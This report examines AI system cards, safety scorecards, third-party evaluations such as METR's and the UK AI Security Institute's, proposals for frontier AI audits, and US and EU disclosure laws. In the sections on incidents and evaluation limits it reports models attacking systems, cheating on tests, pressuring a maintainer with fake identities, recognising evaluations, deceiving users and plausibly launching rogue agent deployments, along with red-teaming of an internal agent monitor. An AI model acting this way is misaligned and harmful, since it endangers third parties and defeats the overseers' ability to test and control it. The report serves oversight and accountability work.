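The "Risk assessment" area relates most closely to the quality of the tests in a system card. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, studies of how much a model helps people, and outside testing. The "Existential safety" area covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling much more powerful AI.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI released Astra and dismissed three safety employees. It also keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means all the reviewers were unimpressed or the panel was divided.

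xAI's scores show how much a rating depends on what it measures. It received 14 out of 100 from Stanford and an F from the Future of Life Institute, but about 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas. The Atlas uses AI models to search public documents and decide whether each subject is present, so a company can score well by mentioning the right subjects. It gives one point out of 100 for red-teaming results, the same as for naming the organisation that developed the model.

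### Do the scorecards reward disclosure more than safety?

A company may improve its score by writing more, without making its models any safer. A company that tests carefully but keeps the results secret would score badly. So IBM's score of 95 does not show that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

This objection is correct about the Stanford index, but that index claims to measure only transparency. The objection is weaker against the AI Safety Index, which also covers harmful incidents, military use, whistleblower protection and results on safety tests that other organisations designed. Its reviewers criticised leading companies for weakening their promises to pause development, and Axios put this finding in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Eight of the nine companies also scored higher on information sharing than overall, so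 talking about safety was not enough to earn a good overall grade.

The Future of Life Institute also looks at how companies ran their tests. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), written for an earlier edition, recorded details such as the elicitation methods, the human baselines, and whether a company tested the version it released. A company would have to do much of this work before it could describe it honestly.

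Still, some of the index's indicators have little to do with how safe a model is. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement about superintelligence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

The best reply to the objection is that disclosure helps other people find mistakes. OpenAI said in the o3 card that it had used the easier format of the virology test, so readers could see why its result differed from SecureBio's. OpenAI then followed SecureBio's recommendation and switched to the harder format for the GPT-5 card. If OpenAI had published only the 59%, the problem would have been much harder to notice.

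However, rankings may do little to encourage companies to disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in the middle of its table, and suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it.

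A scorecard is most useful for deciding which companies to question first. A poor grade for risk assessment is a reason to look for missing tests, though the system card is worth reading whatever the grade.

### A short checklist

These are signs of real work:

- **Unflattering results.** The company reports failures and areas where the new model is worse than the old one, as OpenAI did for gpt-5-main.
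- **Named assessors.** The card identifies the outside testers and states how much time and access they had.
- **Human scores.** The card gives the number of people who took the test and their qualifications.
- **Admitted limits.** The company explains how a test could mislead, such as OpenAI's warning about narrow confidence intervals.
- **Corrected tests.** The company retires or fixes a faulty test and explains why.

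These are signs of thin work:

- **Untested assertions.** The company describes a safeguard but gives no evidence that it works, as with the protections against theft in the GPT-5 card.
- **No decision rule.** No score would clearly have led to a delay or stronger safeguards.
- **Unclear versions.** Readers cannot tell whether the company tested the model it released.
- **Uncounted refusals.** The company treats a low score as a lack of ability without saying how often the model refused to answer.
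- **Tiny improvements.** The company calls a model better because of a lead that could easily be due to chance.

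## Can outsiders check what a system card says?

Outsiders can check how a released model behaves, but much of the evidence behind a system card stays inside the company. How much of that evidence they can check depends on what the company shows them. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded them.

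### What can each level of access confirm?

Anyone with an account can test a released model for as long as they like and publish the results without permission. They can check that the model refuses what the company says it refuses, or repeat a benchmark if they know the settings. But they can't test a helpful-only version or see what happened before the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products.

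An assessor with early access tests the model before its public release. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's ability. METR still judged, partly from extra information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

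If the company also shows the model's reasoning, assessors can look for signs that the model recognised a test or cheated. METR (2026) had this kind of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It reached its own judgement, but it ran only a few tests and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee.

Outsiders can use internal documents to check whether a company's argument follows from its evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, citing a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. Someone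 who read only Anthropic's summary of the survey could not have found the miscounted answer.

Assessors learn most by working inside the company and interviewing its staff, because they can ask what a number means and hear about evidence they would not have known to request. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. The company therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

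### Who pays, and who approves the text?

METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, though it discloses that AI companies give it access to their models and tokens for running them. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

Outside reviews differ in how much control the company has over publication. Anthropic could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and had no right to approve the final report.

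| Work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | The best internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Remove its own non-public information |
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | The model and its reasoning for ten business days, plus company data | Review and edit it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it |
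| METR's November assessment | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information |

Another weakness of the pilot was that any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither central nor easy to defend, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It deserves credit for saying so, but a lack of criticism in such a report does not amount to praise.

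### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than the company can prepare safeguards.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the assessors did not try the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

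#### The estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

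That figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it concerns tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR does not know how far the finding applies to other work.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and the gap between 12 and 2 shows why. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the results and may learn nothing from most of them.

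Unreleased models also affected the result. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had put the speed-up at about 1.7 in a recent system card for a Haiku model, and the estimate rose to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. He thinks someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

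#### The redactions

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had seen, but not the evidence itself. The list included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

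Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would learn a lot from a list of what works. But it is strongest for the most important evidence. The more a finding reveals about how fast a company is moving, the more reason the company has to hide it, and the more the public has to trust the assessor. METR's right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings was therefore very valuable, because without it readers might have thought the benchmark scores were all the evidence.

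Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did so midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders can't easily estimate the share of research computing that goes to safety, so dropping the check was probably a bigger loss to the public than many of the redactions.

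#### What the August report left out

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

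METR's criticism is fair. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But 1.2 and 1.97 are both less than two, and they require very different levels of preparation.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold in November?

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told US regulators in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the two documents and concludes that both statements can be true.

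They concern the same threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
- AI doing the research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

Anthropic could give both answers because of the words "or expects". In the filing, it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the card, it assessed only one current model.

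Mowshowitz accepted the card's conclusions on biology and misalignment, but he described its conclusion on automated research as gaslighting, because METR had estimated a speed-up by a factor of 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, only days earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, had also read the report as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic can defend its claim that it had not yet observed a doubling. METR's range includes values well below two, and the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the threshold is about the whole company's rate of progress, so it should not be judged model by model. Anthropic had warned investors in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The card's verdict would have reassured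 a reader who relied on it, but the company declared the threshold met the next day.

### Why can an honest card still mislead?

Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem to solve. OpenAI judged that Astra's reasoning about how it would be graded had undermined some tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

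In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a case it found in October that is especially hard to interpret. The institute replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better behaved or better at recognising tests. Comparing only the runs in which a model does not mention a test would help a little, but a model can suspect a test without saying so.

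A model may also do well on an alignment test only because the company trained it on similar situations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened.

A card written for a public release may also include little about how the company used the model beforehand. In its pilot, METR looked at AI agents working inside the four companies in February and March 2026. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to shut down. METR chose the period without regard to any launch, so it could study dangers that exist whether or not a company releases the model.

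The company's own monitoring is the main defence against this danger, and outsiders have begun to test it. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An attempt to get past a monitoring system is much stronger evidence of how well it works than a description of it in a system card.

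### How did earlier cards hold up in 2026?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are useful checks on what the cards had covered.

The first was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models. Only after the breach did OpenAI build its test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems, so its earlier cards could not have included a score for it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of runs, far too often for a rare accident, so an earlier test would probably have revealed the problem.

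Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests that summer was a related sign. Cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking another company, but both are attempts to avoid doing the work.

OpenAI ran the new test on Astra before releasing it. METR also did a brief independent investigation of how the agents in the breach behaved. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident.

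The second incident happened in July, about a month after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. In a test by the UK institute, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the result does not show how the public version would have behaved.

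In later replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less. The model may not have believed this, but the result counts against the explanation that it attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. When the institute asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so asking a model what is right is a poor test of what it will do.

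METR's tests for the June release measured how well Mythos 5 could do software and research tasks, not whether it would deceive a stranger to finish a task. The summer's incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk in the September card. Its November card has a section on the UK institute's testing.

Both companies changed their tests after something went wrong, which is better than defending the old ones. But a test based on the last incident may miss other problems, so a system card deserves more weight if it also covers failures that have not happened yet.

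### Would independent audits help?

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious system of "frontier AI audits" in January 2026. Independent experts would use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against agreed standards. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of its models, and cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

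Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. It would be the minimum for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** adds more non-public information and a broader look at the company, with less reliance on its word. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
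- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

In its autumn work at Anthropic, METR had much of the access that AAL-2 would require, but it covered only one question. No outsider can yet rule out that a company is hiding something important.

#### How much would audits cost?

METR's autumn work took about 28 weeks of one person's time. If each of the four kinds of risk needed as much work at each of the four companies in METR's pilot, the total would be about 450 person-weeks, or ten people working full-time for a year. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per person per year, that is $5 million. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be a small fraction of the $3.152 billion that Anthropic alone spent on personnel in the first half of 2026.

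Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days. They therefore recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring between full audits.

#### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to worry about sharing secrets with auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

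Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one. This would have helped with METR's November assessment, because someone with power over Anthropic and no interest in helping its competitors could have read the redacted evidence.

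#### Independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

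Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic, since it can't force the company to show it anything or delay a release. But METR has called one Anthropic report inadequately supported and said that another understated the acceleration, which makes the claim that it is too close to the company less convincing. Friendly pressure can still influence which questions an assessor asks. One member of METR's autumn team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

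Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between a company and an auditor. They also want other ways to pay for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. Waiting periods would delay auditors in hiring the people who best understand frontier developers, because those people have usually worked at one, as Joe Benton did before he joined METR.

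#### Too few auditors

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix than the cost. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to other possible evaluators. But Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If demand for audits grows faster than the number of good auditors, companies may buy certificates from people who don't know what to look for.

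To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. Several of the proposal's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already do this kind of assessment and could gain from more demand for it. An overseer that the auditors do not control would therefore be especially important.

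Cotra raises the more basic problem that an auditor needs a definite claim to check, but companies rarely make precise, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers also have no settled way to measure that risk. A financial auditor can compare accounts with bank statements, but nothing comparable exists for checking the claim that a model is aligned.

Even before that science improves, auditors could confirm which version of a model the company tested, how long staff used it before the release, whether the company left bad results out of the card, and whether monitoring stopped the attacks it was meant to stop. Auditors should start with these questions of fact, because no one yet knows enough to certify that a model is safe.

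## What must companies disclose by law or agreement?

A developer that releases a new frontier model in California must publish a report on it by the day of release, and a system card can serve as that report. The law requires only a short summary, much less than OpenAI published for GPT-5. New York's nearly identical rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. In the European Union, the fullest documents go to the regulator, not the public.

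### Three duties that are easy to confuse

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers have three main duties under it:

- **Publish a safety framework.** The company describes how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and justify any important change within 30 days.
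- **Publish a report on each model.** The company does this before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model.
- **Report serious incidents.** The company tells the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see the report.

A system card can satisfy only the second duty. SB 53 lets a company meet that duty by putting the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", and New York and Illinois copied this clause. A company that published an excellent card but no framework would still be breaking California's law.

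Large developers must also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential too.

### Who must publish what?

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final wording of the RAISE Act. SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table compares both with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

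| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025 for new models; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | Presumed dangerous enough for the strictest rules above 10^25 |
| Public at release | Basic facts and a summary of risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Summary of training data; sometimes a summary of the risk report |
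| Only for the authority | Incidents and internal-use risks | Same, plus details of owners and contacts | Same as New York | Full framework, full risk report, incidents |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

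The state threshold is 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations used in training, including any later training. Where a company is headquartered matters little. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

Disclosure duties depend more on the company's size. Only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must publish a framework or summarise their risk assessments. Smaller developers must publish seven basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The main penalties in all three states also apply only to the large developers.

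Those penalties are tiny for such companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on personnel roughly every 80 minutes. An EU fine could be much larger, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the framework and report requirements in New York and California as identical, but they differ slightly. New York requires a developer to describe its practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the equivalent part of SB 53. A regulator could use that phrase to reject a vague framework.

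The EU's AI Act is binding, while the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code that summer, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which is also OpenAI's name for its formal internal record. They publish a summary only where the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks. The Code is also stricter than SB 53 about thresholds. METR quotes the Code's requirement that thresholds be measurable and include at least one level that the model has not reached. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it sets them.

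### How much of the GPT-5 card would the law require?

OpenAI released GPT-5 before SB 53 applied, and it has not disclosed how much computing power it used for training. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the model is above the state threshold. If a similar model above the threshold came out today, the law would apply to the parts of its card as follows:

| Part of the GPT-5 card | Share of the text | Required by SB 53 today? |
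|---|---|---|
| Data and training | 1% | No |
| Everyday safety tests | 22% | No |
| Red teaming | 6% | Only a summary of work on catastrophic risks |
| Biology tests and safeguards | 29% | Yes, in summary |
| Cybersecurity tests | 13% | Yes, in summary, for attacks the model could carry out alone |
| AI self-improvement tests | 10% | Unclear |
| Underperforming on purpose | 4% | In summary, if OpenAI used the tests to assess loss of control |

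Some answers are uncertain because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The definition does not list faster AI research, although that could lead to the harms it does list.

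OpenAI would also have to disclose the extent to which outside assessors such as METR and Apollo Research were involved, but not what they found. A report that met the legal minimum could probably fit on a few pages.

Some of the most useful material in the GPT-5 system card would remain voluntary. OpenAI would not have to disclose that gpt-5-main had become worse on hate speech, how often gpt-5-thinking deceived users, or how the default model treated people in distress. The EU does require a public summary of training data, the subject the card covers in the least detail.

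The law is stricter about timing, and a delay like the one before Gemini 2.5 Pro's card would now be illegal for a model above the threshold. But the law leaves a gap for updated models, because each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

### Does any rule reach staffing?

None of the three state laws sets a minimum number of safety staff or requires a company to publish how many it has. Illinois comes closest by requiring an independent auditor, from 2028, to assess each large developer's internal controls every year, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An auditor could therefore report that a company's safety chief lacks authority.

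The company must publish that audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's framework and reporting rules, but not whether its safety team is large enough. A company that commits to little in its framework could pass with very few staff.

New York may be able to require more disclosure without a new law. Its Department of Financial Services is to have an office for frontier AI, which can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Annual figures on safety staff and their computing power would seem to qualify.

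The state laws do more to protect safety staff than to increase their number. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents that channel as an improvement on California's law, but SB 53 already requires it. The firm also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

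This protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not reports to journalists or to outside assessors such as METR. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI was about communication with METR, could not rely on this part of the law for those conversations alone.

#### The EU Code's commitment on resources

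The EU Code has the most direct rule on staffing. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning clear responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. Different people must oversee the risks, manage them, support and monitor that work, and check that it is adequate.

Under the Code, the company's leaders must then make sure these people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power.

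The word "appropriate" sets no specific figure, however, and each company first judges what its own risks require. The AI Office can question that judgement, but the public usually can't, because the Code does not require companies to publish their staffing or computing budgets. The rule is therefore more useful to a regulator with time to ask questions than to someone reading a system card.

### The White House Accord

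OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

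The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

The accord is not binding in the way that SB 53 is. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

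The word "team" could therefore mean very little. OpenAI could point to the roughly 200 people it already has. xAI reportedly had a safety team of two or three in March, and it could say that it has a team without adding anyone. The January standards would be a good place to define the term. A useful definition would cover the team's duties, size, and computing power, and whether its head can take a concern directly to the board.

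California's law may indirectly give the promise some force. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have a working safety team could break the law, even though the accord itself is voluntary.

Voluntary promises have a mixed record. METR reports that 16 companies agreed in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and that four more joined later. By December 2025, it counted only 12 companies that had published one, so at least eight of the 20 had apparently not kept the promise.

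In August 2026, leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed on a separate voluntary framework, which the government kept private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) describes it as a framework for reviewing frontier AI systems and asks the president to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether a company has followed the framework.

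### Are companies complying?

There is very little public evidence yet. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and California's has been in effect for less than a year. The state's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general do not have to start producing annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers until 1 January 2027. Those reports will be anonymised, so they may show that incidents happened without identifying the company involved.

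The most detailed study so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026. It describes SB 53 as a "critical first step" in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. The summary gives no compliance rate and describes no penalties. It focuses on choices California still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. Contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives those reports.

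SB 53 is weaker on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism. The Office reviews incident reports and the attorney general can sue, but the law doesn't require routine inspections or audits.

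According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law left audits out. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 leads companies to disclose their intentions, but that verified compliance is needed.

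One public dispute shows how hard compliance is to judge. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two sides disagreed about the meaning of an ambiguous sentence in the framework. A court could settle what the sentence means.

Incident reporting has a similar problem. SB 53 may not have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious known AI incidents of 2026. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily meet that description.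 The Carnegie study is right that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Do legal duties make cards fuller or more guarded?

The argument for legal duties is that voluntary reporting was uneven. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks. A legal minimum should improve disclosure most at the companies that publish least, because they can no longer release a large model without a risk summary.

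The opposing argument is that lawyers will remove anything that could be used against the company. SB 53 gives them reason to, because a company can be liable for misleading statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to follow its own framework. A company whose framework promises eight weeks of testing breaks the law if it does only seven, but a violation is much harder to prove if the framework promises "appropriate" testing.

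Companies have also begun to separate their legal promises from their other safety policies. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic announced a framework for SB 53, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. Separate documents make practical sense because laws and company policies cover different things, but they could also let a company keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that a state can enforce.

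So far, liability does not seem to have stopped the largest developers from disclosing problems. The Claude and Astra cards of September 2026 include failed tests, misbehaviour and doubts about the results, although SB 53 had been in force for eight months. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest company has less reason to hide a mistake. This doesn't prove that the law made the cards more complete, because Anthropic's were already growing before it applied.

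The type of liability may matter too, since Anthropic's November share-sale filing was less reassuring than the system card it published the day before. US securities law punishes companies for leaving out important facts as well as for false statements, while SB 53 makes omissions risky only on a short list of subjects. A longer list, including test settings, human baselines and the time staff spent on testing, would probably improve system cards more than a larger fine would.
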